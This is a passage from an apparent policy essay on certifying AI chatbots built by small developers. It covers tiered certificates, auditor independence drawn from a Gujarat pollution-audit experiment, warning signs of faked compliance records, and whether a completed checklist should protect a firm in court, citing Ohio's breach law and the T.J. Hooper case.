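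Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. It began using its filters that May, so the eleven-month gap began after the company was certified. The certifier had not promised that every filter would work, but a customer could easily have assumed that it had.

A much worse example comes from medical devices. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the auditors' announced visits. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010 by inspecting the factory themselves.

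A tiered certificate for small AI developers would be clearest if each tier named the level of checking. "Self-declared" would mean the founder signed, "records checked" would mean an inspector read the transcripts, and "independently tested" would mean an examiner attacked the product. A clinic could ask for the "records checked" tier from anyone handling its patients' records. The certificate should name the product version and lapse when the model changes, unless the firm reruns its tests.

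Who pays the certifier also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A public body could copy this arrangement for AI by collecting certification fees and choosing the certifiers.

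### Signs that checking has failed

The Gujarat auditors reported too many results just inside the limit, a pattern anyone could have found in their data. If a checklist item requires a chatbot to withstand 90% of attacks and most firms report 90% or 91%, somebody should repeat a few of the tests.

A record that shows no problems is another warning sign. The item on outside libraries, for instance, lets a colleague approve an exception, and ordinary projects will sometimes need one. When a firm has ticked all twelve items on five products without recording a single exception, failed test or late review, it is more often because somebody filled in the form in one sitting than because the firm is excellent.

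Inspectors should also compare evidence across products. Submissions for two chatbots built on the same model can reasonably include the same test results from the supplier, but not the same transcripts of tests on their own customers' records. Identical wording, timestamps or error counts suggest that someone copied a template, and simple software can find these matches across thousands of submissions.

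Incidents at firms that passed are the most important evidence and the hardest to interpret. One leak proves little, because a firm can pass 300 tests without a failure and still have a failure rate of almost 1%. The public body should compare incidents per user at firms that passed and at similar firms that did not take part. If the rates are the same, examiners need to find out whether firms lied about doing the steps or did steps that don't work, because stricter inspection fixes only the first problem. Firms with good reporting channels will also seem to have more incidents, so the comparison should include cases that patients and journalists find as well as the firms' own reports.

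### Whether a completed list should protect a developer in court

Suppose the clinic's chatbot leaks a patient's appointment, the patient sues, and the firm shows the court a completed checklist. The court could ignore the checklist, treat it as evidence of reasonable care, or dismiss the case because of it.

Some legal protection would give small firms a reason to follow the checklist. Ohio has offered this for data breaches since 2018. A business that maintains a written security programme in line with a recognised framework, such as NIST's, has a defence against claims that poor security caused the breach. When the framework changes, the business has a year to adopt the new version if it wants to keep that defence.

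Complete immunity would go too far, because it would leave the patient to bear the loss and remove the firm's reason to fix dangers that aren't on the list, which its editors can be slow to add. American courts have long resisted treating common practice as proof of care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

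The presumption of reasonable care discussed earlier is a better fit, if the firm has to earn it. A signature alone shouldn't be enough, or the law would reward firms for ticking items that nobody has checked. The firm should have had its records inspected before the incident, and the presumption should cover only the harm that the checklist item addresses. Passing the test for leaks doesn't show whether the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. The patient could still win by proving that the firm knew of a flaw or that the records were false.

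If every unticked box counts against a developer in court, developers will tick boxes they shouldn't. Courts could make honesty less risky by accepting a recorded exception with a sensible reason as a form of compliance.

Frontier developers have a weaker claim to any of this, because they often know more about their models than the list's editors do and because the harm could be far larger than they could pay for. A company whose private figures showed 1.97 should not be able to defend itself by pointing to a checklist item that covered only whether the figure had reached two.
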